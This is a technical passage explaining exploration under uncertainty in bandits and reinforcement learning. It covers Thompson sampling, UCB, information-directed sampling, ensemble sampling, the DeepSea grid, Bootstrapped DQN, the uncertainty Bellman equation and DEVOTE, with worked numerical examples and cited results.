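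The earlier ensemble gave two scans, A and B, disease probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Its joint prediction implies that the forecast for B should rise to 0.55 if A is diseased and fall to 0.175 if not, which averages to $0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.175 = 0.40$. If retraining instead gives 0.60 and 0.20, the average is 0.44, so the agent can expect its forecast for B to rise by 0.04 before it learns whether A is diseased.

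Reason and colleagues measure this with an incoherence ratio, the squared average shift divided by the variance of the shifts. In the example, it is $0.04^2 / 0.0384 \approx 0.04$. The evaluator needs no test labels because the agent generates the new data from its own predictions, but the evaluator has to retrain the agent many times.

Incoherence can change which data an agent chooses. EPIG has several formulas that agree when Bayesian updating is exact. One subtracts the expected entropy after the update from the entropy of the current forecast. Another replaces the current forecast with the average updated forecast. In a linear model with a variational approximation, data chosen with the first formula led to an excess loss of 0.27 nats, compared with 0.16 for random selection and 0.008 for the second formula.

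Reason and colleagues then tested eight approximate methods on 1,000 problems modelled on the Neural Testbed. The two formulas led to different choices of data in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the method. Methods with a higher incoherence ratio tended to have more distorted EPIG scores (rank correlation 0.73). But the ratio did not predict the loss from a changed decision, which depended on how accurate the method's predictions were to begin with. For example, variational weights and a pretrained transformer were about equally incoherent, but the loss from a changed decision was 0.030 nats with variational weights and 0.0035 nats with the transformer.

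This fits the earlier doubt about the −0.01 in the neural bandit. When methods differ in accuracy, that difference affects their decisions, and a joint score cannot replace a marginal one. Reason and colleagues tested only agents that choose data by looking one update ahead, and measured prediction loss, so their results don't show how incoherence affects regret in a bandit.

### A checklist

The tests below go roughly from cheap to expensive. An agent that fails an early one is seldom worth putting through the rest.

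| Test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Marginal log loss and calibration on held-out data | The agent does worse than a well-tuned single network |
| Joint loss with twice as many sampled networks | The loss keeps falling, so the earlier score was biased |
| Joint loss on dyadic groups, compared with the product of the agent's own marginals | The two are nearly equal, so the agent has no useful joint prediction |
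| The same comparison on random groups | The joint loss is higher than the product's, so the agent invents dependence between unrelated inputs |
| Dyadic loss at several training-set sizes | The agent matches a single network when data are scarce, which suggests missing or weak prior functions |
| Average forecast after retraining on outcomes drawn from the agent's own predictions | The average differs from the current forecast, so scores such as EPIG may choose the wrong data |
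| A small simulated decision problem, with the action rule the agent will really use | Regret is no lower than with a greedy single network, or grows in proportion to the number of rounds |

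## Choosing the next action from uncertain predictions

An agent with a good joint prediction still needs a rule for choosing an action from it. Planning over every later observation would give the best choice but is rarely practical, so most agents use a simpler rule that depends only on the current posterior. For bandits, the main rules are Thompson sampling, upper confidence bounds and information-directed sampling.

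### Three rules

In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent draws an environment from its posterior and takes the action that is best in that environment. Its probability of taking an action therefore equals the posterior probability that the action is best. With an epistemic neural network, the agent draws an environment by sampling one value of the epistemic index.

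A rule based on upper confidence bounds (UCB) computes, for each action, the highest mean reward that the data still make plausible. The agent takes the action with the highest bound. UCB1, a version by Auer and colleagues, uses

$$B_t(a) = \hat{f}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log t}{N_t(a)}},$$

where $\hat{f}_t(a)$ is the average reward from action $a$ so far and $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried it. The second term shrinks with each trial and grows slowly while the agent neglects the action. Bayes UCB instead uses a high quantile of the posterior, $1 - 1/t$ in round $t$.

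Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed a rule that weighs regret against information. Let $A^*$ be the unknown best action. The agent computes $\Delta(a)$, the regret it expects from taking action $a$ in this round, and $g(a)$, the mutual information between $A^*$ and the outcome of $a$. It then finds the probabilities $\pi(a)$ that minimise the information ratio

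$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\big(\sum_a \pi(a)\Delta(a)\big)^2}{\sum_a \pi(a)\, g(a)}$$

and draws its action from them. The ratio is the squared regret paid per unit of information about which action is best. Some minimising set of probabilities always uses at most two actions, so the agent only has to search over pairs.

### One round with two treatments

Suppose treatment A has a known value of 0.5. Treatment B is new, and the posterior for its value is roughly normal with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1.

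Under Thompson sampling, the agent draws a value for B and chooses B if the draw exceeds 0.5. Because 0.5 is one standard deviation above B's mean, the agent chooses B 16% of the time.

A UCB agent that uses the 95th percentile computes an upper bound of 0.56 for B and chooses B with probability 1. If the results left B's mean at 0.4, the agent would give B to about 40 patients in a row before the bound fell below 0.5.

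For information-directed sampling, the expected regret of A is the average amount by which B exceeds 0.5, counting zero when it doesn't. This is 0.0083. The expected regret of B is 0.1 higher. Only B provides information, so if the agent chooses B with probability $q$, the ratio is

$$\frac{(0.0083 + 0.1\,q)^2}{q\, g(B)}.$$

The minimum is at $q = 0.0083/0.1$, or about 8%. The size of $g(B)$ does not affect this value of $q$ because A gives no information.

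The randomness in this answer is needed because a deterministic rule that depends only on the posterior will pick A forever once it picks A, since A's results leave the posterior unchanged. Russo and Van Roy show that the knowledge gradient gets stuck in this way. Suppose B's success probability is either 3/4, with probability 0.2, or 1/4. One success raises the forecast for B only to 0.46, still below the forecast for A, so the knowledge gradient assigns no value to trying B. Information-directed sampling tries B with probability 1/3, and Thompson sampling with probability 1/5.

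### An informative action that can never be best

Thompson sampling and UCB only take actions that might be the best. Russo and Van Roy use a bandit to show how this can hurt performance. One of ten actions always gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give 0, with each equally likely to be the good one. An eleventh action, action 0, gives $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the good action. It never gives more than 1/2, so it can't be the best, but its reward reveals $\theta$.

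Thompson sampling and UCB work through the ten actions one at a time and fail 4.5 times on average before they find the good one. For information-directed sampling, the comparison is:

| Action | Expected regret | Information gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 0.90 | 0.33 | 2.49 |
| Action 0 | 0.85 | 2.30 | 0.32 |

The agent takes action 0 once and then knows the answer. A greedy agent would also start with action 0, because its expected reward is 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the others. But information-directed sampling would take action 0 even if the action gave no reward, in which case its ratio would be 0.43.

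In a second example, closer to real search problems, one of 1,024 compounds is active. The agent can test any mixture, and its reward is the active compound's share of that mixture. Testing the active compound alone gives the highest reward, so Thompson sampling tests compounds one at a time and needs about 512 tests on average. Information-directed sampling tests half of the remaining candidates together and finds the active compound in ten tests. This sacrifices no expected reward on any test, because every mixture of the remaining candidates has the same expected reward as a single candidate.

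### Regret bounds

If every bound in UCB is valid, the best action's mean is at most its own bound, which is at most the bound of the chosen action. The regret in a round is therefore no more than the gap between the chosen action's bound and its mean, which is at most twice the second term of $B_t(a)$. Over $T$ rounds and $K$ actions, the total regret is at most $4\sqrt{2KT\log T}$, apart from the rare rounds in which a bound fails. Russo and Van Roy note that MOSS, a variant with slightly different bounds, achieves the best possible worst-case rate up to a constant.

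The other two rules share the information argument from the earlier proof for approximate Thompson sampling. If the information ratio never exceeds $\Gamma$, and $H(A^*)$ is the entropy of the best action at the start, the argument gives

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \sqrt{\Gamma\, H(A^*)\, T}.$$

For Thompson sampling, $\Gamma$ is at most $K/2$ in any bandit, and this bound gives the learning term in the theorem of Wen and colleagues. If rewards are linear in $d$ features, $\Gamma$ is at most $d/2$. With 1,000 actions, ten features and 10,000 rounds, the general bound is 5,877 and the linear one is 588. Information-directed sampling minimises the ratio, so all such bounds also apply to it.

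Rules with the same bound can perform differently, as Russo and Van Roy found in simulations with ten independent actions, rewards of 0 or 1, flat priors and 1,000 rounds.

| Rule | Average regret | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed sampling | 18.0 | 13.3 | 51.9 |
| Bayes UCB | 22.8 | 20.1 | 47.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 25.3 | 53.9 |
| UCB1 | 130.7 | 131.6 | 160.4 |

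Choosing at random would lose about 409. UCB1 does badly because its bounds are loose. When an action has been tried 100 times in 1,000 rounds, UCB1 adds 0.37 to an average whose standard error is at most 0.05. Information-directed sampling does best in a typical run, but its bad runs are about as bad as Thompson sampling's. All the Bayesian rules here had the exact posterior, which a neural network does not provide.

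### What each rule needs from a network

Thompson sampling needs a draw that is consistent across actions. Suppose treatment B comes in ten nearly identical doses with the same unknown value. If the agent uses one epistemic index for all ten doses, it draws a single value for B and tries some dose in 16% of rounds, as before. If it drew a new index for each dose, the highest of the ten independent draws would exceed 0.5 in 82% of rounds, and the agent would choose B far too often.

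A UCB agent can evaluate each action separately, for instance by taking the 95th percentile of the values that many sampled networks predict for it. The percentile must reflect uncertainty about the mean reward. A marginal prediction of the next outcome doesn't contain that uncertainty, as we saw in the example of the fair and fixed coins.

The information gain is the hardest to estimate. Russo and Van Roy suggest approximating it with sampled models. The agent groups the models by which action each rates highest, and averages each action's predicted reward within each group. It then replaces $g(a)$ with the variance of action $a$'s averages across the groups. An action scores highly if its predicted reward depends strongly on which action is best. The bounds with $K/2$ and $d/2$ still hold, and the average regret in the simulation was 18.1, compared with 18.0 for exact information gains.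 But the method needs enough sampled networks to fill the groups, and an ensemble of ten gives at most ten candidates for the best action.

### When the stated uncertainty is wrong

Return to treatments A and B, and suppose the correct standard deviation for B is 0.1 but the network states something else.

| Stated standard deviation | Thompson sampling tries B | 95% upper bound for B | Information-directed sampling tries B |
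|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.3% | 0.48 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0.56 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 0.73 | 40% |

Information-directed sampling is the more sensitive of the two random rules in this example. The UCB agent never tries B if the network outputs 0.05. With the same output, Bayes UCB, whose quantile rises over time, would first try B in round 44. With an output of 0.025, it would wait about 32,000 rounds.

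An agent that overstates its uncertainty tries B too often, but each trial provides data that helps correct the error. After 100 trials with yes-or-no results, an initial standard deviation of 0.2 falls to 0.049, close to the 0.045 reached from the correct initial value. An agent that understates its uncertainty gets little of this data. If it tried B in 2.3% of rounds, it would need about 4,400 rounds to reach 100 trials. If the network's standard deviation for B were 0.02, Thompson sampling would try B about once in 3.5 million rounds. The results from A would match the agent's forecasts, and the agent would have no evidence that its forecast for B was overconfident.

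*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) describes this feedback loop. An agent stuck on one poor action collects a lot of data about it. Its approximate posterior then agrees with the exact posterior for the same data, since both describe the chosen action well and stay near the prior for the rest. Comparing the two posteriors would show little error even though the agent had already lost a great deal of reward.

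### Errors that persist

In the example with the wrong initial standard deviation, more data could correct the error. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) proved in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that if the approximation has a constant error in every round, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, however small the error is.

The proof that an agent can over-explore involves shifting a little posterior probability from environments where the truly best action is optimal to environments where a worse one is. If the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the agent's is allowed to be $\epsilon$, the agent can take the worse of two actions in at least a fraction $1 - e^{-\epsilon}$ of rounds, however much data it has. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a gap of 0.1 between the actions' expected rewards, the agent loses about 1,000 in total expected reward over a million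 rounds. A regret term proportional to $T$, like the one in the theorem of Wen and colleagues, is therefore hard to avoid, though the loss in this example is much smaller than their $\sqrt{2\epsilon}\,T$.

An agent can under-explore by ignoring every environment in which the action it neglects is better. Suppose action 1 is better than action 2, but the prior gives action 2 a 90% chance of being better. The agent samples only environments in which action 2 is better, so it always takes action 2. The KL divergence, now taken from the agent's distribution to the exact one, is $\log(1/0.9) = 0.105$. If the results of action 2 give no information about the gap between the two actions, the probability stays at 90% and the divergence stays at 0.105 forever.

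Phan and colleagues show that occasional random choices can fix under-exploration. The agent chooses at random with a probability that shrinks over time, such as $1/t$, as long as these probabilities add up to infinity. With $1/t$, that is only about 14 random choices in a million rounds. The data then make the exact posterior concentrate on the best action. An approximation with a bounded divergence in this second direction must concentrate there too, because the divergence is large whenever the approximation gives substantial probability to something the posterior has almost ruled out. Regret per round then approaches zero, even if the bound is large. Random choices cannot help an agent that already over-explores.

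They also simulated two actions with true values of 0.6 and 0.5 and a prior that favoured the worse action. Multiplying the posterior's standard deviation by either 4.5 or 0.3 raised regret. The occasional random choices reduced regret only for the narrowed posterior. In a bandit with 50 actions, the random choices also helped a variational approximation and an ensemble of five.

The theorems concern the worst approximation that a given divergence allows, and real methods may make less harmful errors. Still, the theorems show that a designer cannot rely on a small divergence alone.

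### How many ensemble members are enough

Ensemble sampling is Thompson sampling with an ensemble. In each round, the agent picks a member at random and takes the action with the highest value by that member's estimates. If the members' values for treatment B are independent draws from the correct posterior, the chance that every member's estimate for B is below its estimate for treatment A is 42% with five members, 18% with ten and 0.6% with thirty. When that happens, the agent never tries B, because trials of A don't change any member's estimate of B.

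Theorists have worked out how large an ensemble is enough for linear bandits, where the reward is linear in $d$ features. An early proof from 2017 was wrong. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) gave the first rigorous proof that about $d \log T$ members are enough for regret of order $d^{5/2}\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) lowered the regret bound to $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ with the same number of members, which matches the known rate for Thompson sampling.

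They also proved that an ensemble with $d/2$ members or fewer can have regret proportional to $T$. To see why, suppose the agent may choose any direction in $d$-dimensional space. Each member starts from a random vector and later changes only along directions the agent has tried. However long it runs, the agent therefore only tries actions in the space spanned by the starting vectors, which has at most $d/2$ dimensions.

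Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, came closer to this limit. Their agent keeps its data but redraws the random perturbations of all members whenever the amount of data in some direction has doubled. It needs about $d \log d + d \log\log T$ members. Ignoring constants, this is about 720 for 100 features and a million rounds, compared with 1,380 for $d \log T$. With a finite number of actions $K$, the regret is of order $d\sqrt{T \log K}$, a rate that researchers had previously proved for Thompson sampling but not for ensembles.

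The constants are far too large to guide practice. The theorem of Janz and colleagues requires at least $2000\,d\log(T/\delta)$ ensemble members, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. With ten features, 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 276,000 members. Hwang and Oh found much smaller ensembles competitive in experiments. The proofs also make the members vary more than samples from the exact posterior would, by a factor that grows with $d$, so that enough of them overestimate the best action's value. This underconfidence makes sense because overconfidence is much harder to correct.

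### The 2018 comparison and what followed

Riquelme and colleagues tested about a dozen kinds of approximate posterior on contextual bandits built from real datasets. Most of the agents used Thompson sampling, and the networks had two hidden layers of 100 units. They guessed the settings in advance. The table shows regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, averaged over 50 runs.

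| Agent | Mushroom | Statlog | Forest cover | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy network | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 |
| Epsilon-greedy network | 5.0 | 2.1 | 27.4 | 12.4 |
| Ensemble of ten | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 9.2 |
| Dropout | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 17.6 |
| Variational weights | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 |
| Bayesian last layer | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| Greedy linear model | 14.3 | 11.3 | 35.3 | 2.2 |
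| Linear model, exact posterior | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 |

The variational networks did badly mainly because an agent that has to act every round cannot fully train them. Riquelme and colleagues checked this with a linear model, for which the best variational solution has a formula. Incomplete training caused a much larger loss than the approximation itself. They recommended the Bayesian last layer, whose uncertainty needs no gradual training. The linear model with an exact posterior ranked better on average than any of the networks, despite its simpler predictions.

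In another test relevant to joint predictions, they took the exact posterior of a linear model and kept the correct variance of each weight but discarded the correlations between weights. On the forest data, regret rose from 34% of the random level to 95%, because the agent drew and acted on combinations of weights that the data had already ruled out. A different diagonal approximation, the one variational methods aim for, understates the variances but rarely produces such combinations, and its regret stayed at 34%.

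Later work has changed some of these conclusions. The 2018 ensembles had no prior functions, and agents with better joint predictions had lower regret in the neural bandit of *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*. The Bayesian last layer has since done worse, with high regret in Cai and colleagues' news-recommendation tests. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) tested a version of Thompson sampling that favours environments with high rewards and so explores more aggressively. This version did best in linear bandits but tended to be weaker with neural networks on six real datasets, so more exploration does not reliably make up for a poor posterior.

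### When greedy choice explores enough

Some agents do well without any measure of uncertainty. On the financial data in the table, the greedy linear model had less than half the regret of the one with an exact posterior. Epsilon-greedy networks also did nearly as well as ensembles overall, with average ranks among some fifty variants of 23.2 to 24.4 for the three epsilon-greedy networks and 22.4 to 22.9 for the three ensembles. Riquelme and colleagues concluded that the randomness of ordinary network training often provides enough exploration, which makes more complicated methods hard to justify in those cases.

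Variation between inputs can also make a greedy agent explore. Suppose a new drug's advantage over the standard one is $b + x$, where $x$ is a measurement that varies between patients with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $b$ is the same for everyone. The true $b$ is 0, but the agent estimates it as −1. If all patients had $x = 0$, a greedy agent would never prescribe the new drug. With varied patients, it prescribes the drug to the 16% whose $x$ exceeds 1, and their results correct the estimate of $b$ for everyone. The variation between patients has the same effect as the spread of the posterior in Thompson sampling, but the agent never prescribes a drug it expects to be worse.

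This works only if the inputs vary enough and the model applies what it learns from one input to others. If $x$ had a standard deviation of 0.2, only one patient in 3.5 million would get the new drug. The real datasets suited greedy agents in this respect, because the inputs arrived in random order and every agent began by trying each action three times.

Riquelme and colleagues built the wheel bandit to remove these advantages. Each input is a random point in a disc of radius 1. A safe action always gives a reward of about 1.2. Each of the four other actions gives about 1, except in the outer ring, where one of them gives about 50. Which one depends on the quadrant. If the ring starts at a radius of 0.95, it contains about 10% of the inputs. An agent that has settled on the safe action and chooses at random in 1% of rounds finds the large reward about once in 5,000 rounds. Greedy networks,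 dropout and ensembles without prior functions all did poorly, while the Bayesian last layer had almost ten times less regret.

A designer with a record of past inputs can check for this problem before deployment by counting how often a greedy agent would choose each action on those inputs. If the agent would almost never choose some action, varied inputs won't correct a mistaken forecast for it.

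## Exploration when rewards come many steps later

In a bandit, the agent can try any action in any round. In an MDP, it may need many steps to reach the state where an untried action is available, and it may get no sign along the way of whether getting there is worthwhile.

### The DeepSea grid

Researchers test for this difficulty with DeepSea, a grid of $N$ rows and $N$ columns. *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021) describes an agent that starts in the top left cell and moves down one row at each step, either to the left or to the right. In the usual version, each move to the right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$ and each move to the left gives 0. The bottom right corner gives a reward of 1, but the agent reaches it only by moving right on all $N$ steps of the episode. The best policy earns 0.99 per episode, while always moving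 left earns 0.

An agent that moves at random makes all $N$ correct moves with probability $1/2^N$, so it needs $2^N$ episodes on average to see the reward once. That is about a million episodes for $N = 20$ and $10^{15}$ for $N = 50$. Epsilon-greedy is even slower. In early episodes, the agent learns only that moving right is penalized, so its greedy action is left. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it moves right with probability 0.05 at each step and completes all twenty moves about once in $10^{26}$ episodes. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), an agent without directed exploration could not solve grids deeper than about 14 within 100,000 episodes.

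A bonus for uncertainty about the immediate reward doesn't solve the problem. After a few episodes, the agent has learned both rewards available in the first cell, so the bonus there has almost disappeared, even though the agent has never reached the corner.

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) uses a smaller example, a row of seven states. The agent starts in the middle and has three steps. The left end gives a small known reward and the right end an unknown one. Suppose the left end pays 0.1, while the right end pays 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Going right gives up 0.05 in expected reward but gains an average of 0.045 in each later episode, so it is worthwhile if at least two more follow. The first step to the right gives neither reward nor information, so the agent has to plan three steps ahead for information, just as it would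 for a reward, to recognize that step's value.

Deep exploration, as Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) use the term in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, means considering both what an action reveals immediately and how it affects what the agent can learn later. An agent that explores this way may accept losses over several steps to reach something informative. Solving the Bayes-adaptive MDP would give perfect deep exploration but takes far too much computation, so practical methods approximate it.

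### Posterior sampling for whole MDPs

Thompson sampling extends to MDPs if the agent draws a complete MDP, with all its transitions and rewards, instead of a value for each action. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) repeats four steps:

1. Draw one MDP from the posterior.
2. Compute the best policy for that MDP.
3. Follow the policy for a whole episode.
4. Update the posterior with the results.

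The second step passes uncertainty back to earlier decisions. If the corner has a high reward in the sampled MDP, planning gives a high value to every cell on the diagonal that leads there, including the first.

The third step is just as important. Suppose an agent in a 20-row DeepSea knows everything except whether the corner holds a reward, and considers both possibilities equally likely. If it keeps the same sample for the whole episode, it reaches the corner in half of its episodes. If it redraws at every step, it moves left as soon as a draw has no reward in the corner. Nothing it sees on the way changes the posterior, so it needs twenty draws in a row with a reward there, which again happens about once in a million episodes. Even if the agent is 90% sure of the reward, it reaches the corner in only 12% of episodes when it redraws, compared with 90% when it doesn't.

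### Randomized value functions

Computing the best policy for a sampled MDP is practical only if the MDP is small. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues therefore sample a value function directly. The value function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

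where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state.

Randomized least-squares value iteration starts from the last step of the episode. It adds random noise to the observed rewards and fits a value function to them, regularizing the fit towards a random draw from the prior. It then works back one step at a time to the first step, adding the fitted values to each step's noisy rewards to form the new targets. Where there are no data, the fitted values stay close to the prior draw, and because later values enter earlier targets, the draw's effect spreads back to the first step.

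Suppose the agent has visited every DeepSea cell except the corner, and its prior for the corner's reward is standard normal. In nearly half of the fits, the sampled reward exceeds the total penalty of 0.01 for moving right, so moving right has the higher value at every step towards the corner. The agent follows one fitted function for an entire episode. A method from 1998 also sampled value functions, but it drew a new one at each step, so it did not explore deeply.

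Osband and colleagues bound the expected regret of a version for small MDPs by order $H\sqrt{SAHL}$, up to logarithmic factors, for $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $L$ episodes. This is larger than a known lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, although the lower bound is for the worst-case MDP and theirs is an average over a particular prior.

They also distinguish their approach from distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the distribution of total rewards across repeated episodes. That distribution captures aleatoric uncertainty, so for a slot machine it stays wide even when the odds are known, whereas a distribution over value functions narrows to a point.

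### Bootstrapped DQN

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network trained to satisfy the Bellman equation. For each stored step, training moves its prediction $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. An older copy of the network, called the target network, computes $Q(s',a')$ to keep training stable.

Bootstrapped DQN gives the network several output heads on a shared body. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and follows it until the episode ends. Each head also has its own target network, so disagreement between heads about later states carries over to earlier ones. Suppose three of ten heads give an unvisited cell a value of 0.5, and the rest give it 0. After enough updates, those three heads also assign about 0.5 to the path leading there, and the agent takes it in about 30% of episodes. If all heads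 trained on their average prediction, they would all learn a value of 0.15 for the preceding cell and no longer disagree about it.

It is enough that some head overestimates the value of the next unvisited state, because training then spreads this value to the states before it. No head needs to rate "right" highest at every step from the beginning, which would be exponentially unlikely.

In runs of 2,000 episodes on chains of increasing length, only Bootstrapped DQN's learning time grew gradually. Versions that resampled the head at every step or used all the heads together failed on long chains. Osband and colleagues calculated that any shallow explorer needs at least $99 + 2^{N-11}$ episodes on average for a chain of length $N$, which exceeds 2,000 from $N = 22$ onwards.

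On 49 Atari games, Bootstrapped DQN with ten heads reached human performance about 30% faster than DQN, but its peak scores were similar. In many of these games, small rewards lead towards larger ones, so random exploration already works fairly well. Training each head on a different random share of the data made little difference, so in the main Atari runs every head saw all of the data. The heads still differed because they had different random starting weights and separate targets. Osband and colleagues warned that these differences would not always be enough, and later work added prior functions to make the heads more varied.

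### The uncertainty Bellman equation

*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) passes back a variance instead of a sample. Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the local uncertainty from the rewards and transitions of a single step, and let $\bar{P}$ be the average transition probabilities under the posterior. For a policy $\pi$, the equation is

$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \bar{P}(s' \mid s,a)\, \pi(a' \mid s')\, u(s',a'),$$

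and under some technical conditions $u$ is an upper bound on the posterior variance of the policy's value.

This works because the variances of independent quantities add, while their standard deviations do not. Methods that add up a separate bonus for each step can therefore give long chains too large a bonus. Suppose one action gives a single reward whose mean has a standard deviation of 1, and another leads through 100 states, each with an uncertain mean reward of standard deviation 0.1. The total variance is 1 for both actions. But if each step earns a bonus equal to its standard deviation, the bonuses total 10 for the second action and 1 for the first. In general, the bonus for a chain of $H$ steps is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. When the first action was better, an agent with such bonuses took much longer to discover this than one using the uncertainty Bellman equation, and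 had much higher regret.

The uncertainty that reaches the first cell depends on the policy in the equation. Suppose the only uncertainty in a 20-row DeepSea is a variance of 1 at the corner. All of it propagates back to the first cell under a policy that always moves right, but under a policy that moves at random, the variance halves at each row and only about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ arrives. An agent therefore has to compute the uncertainty for a policy that would visit the uncertain states.

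The result is also a separate variance for each state and action, which does not capture how values in different states depend on one another. An agent can add a multiple of the standard deviation to each value and act on the sum, but it cannot sample a consistent value function from the variances alone. The local term is also hard to obtain for large problems. *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) explains that the method then estimates it from pseudo-counts, which approximate how often the agent has visited similar states.

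### One epistemic index per episode

ENN-DQN, from *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, generalises Bootstrapped DQN to any epistemic neural network. At the start of an episode, the agent draws an epistemic index $z$ and then always takes the action with the highest predicted value for that $z$. The training loss for one stored step is

$$\Big(f_\theta(s,z)_a - r - \gamma \max_{a'} f_{\theta^-}(s',z)_{a'}\Big)^2,$$

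averaged over several values of $z$, where $\theta^-$ denotes the target network's weights. The same index appears in the prediction and the target, so each value of $z$ defines one value function that is consistent over time.

On bsuite, the six agents differed most on DeepSea:

| Network | Result on exploration tasks |
|---|---|
| Single network | Very poor |
| Plain ensemble | Similar to the single network |
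| Dropout | Similar to the single network |
| Linear hypermodel | Better, but fails on the hardest tasks |
| Ensemble with prior functions | Consistently solves large DeepSea grids |
| Epinet | Consistently solves large DeepSea grids |

All six used one index per episode, so committing to an index for a whole episode is not enough by itself. If the networks agree about states they have never seen, it makes no difference which one the agent follows. The results fit the earlier correlation between joint prediction scores and performance on bsuite. The epinet succeeded with an index of only two dimensions, although even a 20-row grid has about a million possible paths.

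### Novelty bonuses

A popular alternative gives the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The simplest bonus shrinks with the number of visits $n$ to a state, for example as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In large problems, where the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, pseudo-counts from a density model can replace the visit counts. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation error is low on familiar states and high elsewhere, so it serves as the bonus.

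These bonuses can produce deep exploration because the agent adds them to the reward, and ordinary value learning then carries future bonuses back to the first step. But adding one bonus per step overstates the uncertainty of long paths, as in the example with 100 states.

Novelty bonuses can also reward exploration that has nothing to do with the task. Osband and colleagues point out that a density model helps only if it groups states in a way that suits the task, and the agent doesn't learn this grouping from rewards. A robot that has to open a door might collect bonuses by leafing through every book in the room. A robot that explores based on uncertainty about values would have no reason to read the books if its value function already predicts that they don't affect the reward.

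*Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents that must prepare for any reward function before they know which one they will get. The agent looks for the policy whose value its ensemble is most uncertain about and follows it to collect data. On simulated control tasks, it needed considerably less data than agents that used separate exploration methods.

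### DEVOTE and three ways value uncertainty fails

Agents based on value uncertainty have often worked in one environment and failed in another. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) traced this inconsistency to three problems and built an agent, DEVOTE, with a remedy for each.

The first problem is that uncertainty can disappear between clusters of data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained networks on three narrow clusters along a line. A plain ensemble and an ensemble with ordinary prior functions both became confident in the gaps, where their predictions were wrong. The ordinary prior functions were small random networks whose outputs were almost straight lines over this range. Two points determine a straight line, so when training cancelled these priors at the clusters, it also cancelled them in the gaps.

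DEVOTE instead builds its prior functions from $m$ random cosine waves:

$$g(x,z) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(\omega_i^\top x + b_i),$$

with different frequencies $\omega_i$ and shifts $b_i$ for each index $z$. With enough waves, $g$ behaves like a Gaussian process in which the values at two inputs a distance $d$ apart have correlation $e^{-d^2/(2\ell^2)}$. The length scale $\ell$ therefore controls how far the effect of an observation reaches. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.01 at $3\ell$.

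They also tested the priors on eight standard regression datasets, leaving out the middle third of the data along one input. The first score below is the probability that a badly predicted input from the gap gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar input, so random guessing would score 0.5. The second is the correlation between uncertainty and prediction error.

| Method | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Correlation with error |
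|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Ensemble with ordinary priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Ensemble with Fourier priors, $\ell = 0.25$ | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The Fourier priors were best at showing where data were missing, but the bootstrapped ensemble was better at showing how large the errors were.

A second problem arises during value learning. If the prediction is a trainable network $f$ plus a prior function $g$, the Bellman loss trains $f$ as if the reward were

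$$r + \gamma g(s',a',z) - g(s,a,z).$$

In principle this is harmless, because $f = Q - g$ solves the equation exactly. But a real network has to fit a rapidly varying target built partly from its own predictions. The prior therefore acts as noise in the reward, and the errors spread from state to state.

DEVOTE divides the work among three trainable networks. A base network $b$ learns the ordinary value, a corrector $c$ learns to cancel the prior on visited states, and a third network $w$ learns how much uncancelled prior lies ahead. With primes for the next state and action, the loss is

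$$\underbrace{(r + \gamma b' - b)^2}_{\text{reward}} + \underbrace{(g + c)^2}_{\text{local novelty}} + \underbrace{\big(\gamma(g' + c' + w') - w\big)^2}_{\text{future novelty}}.$$

Diaz-Bone and colleagues prove that, for fixed targets and sufficiently flexible networks, a minimiser of this loss also minimises the usual one. The separation only prevents the three networks from compensating for one another's errors. When they froze a policy for balancing a pole on a cart and learned its value, the new loss kept uncertainty low in states the policy often visited and high elsewhere, while the usual loss gave nearly the same uncertainty everywhere. On a simulated running robot, the new loss improved both uncertainty measures only for length scales of 2.5 or more.

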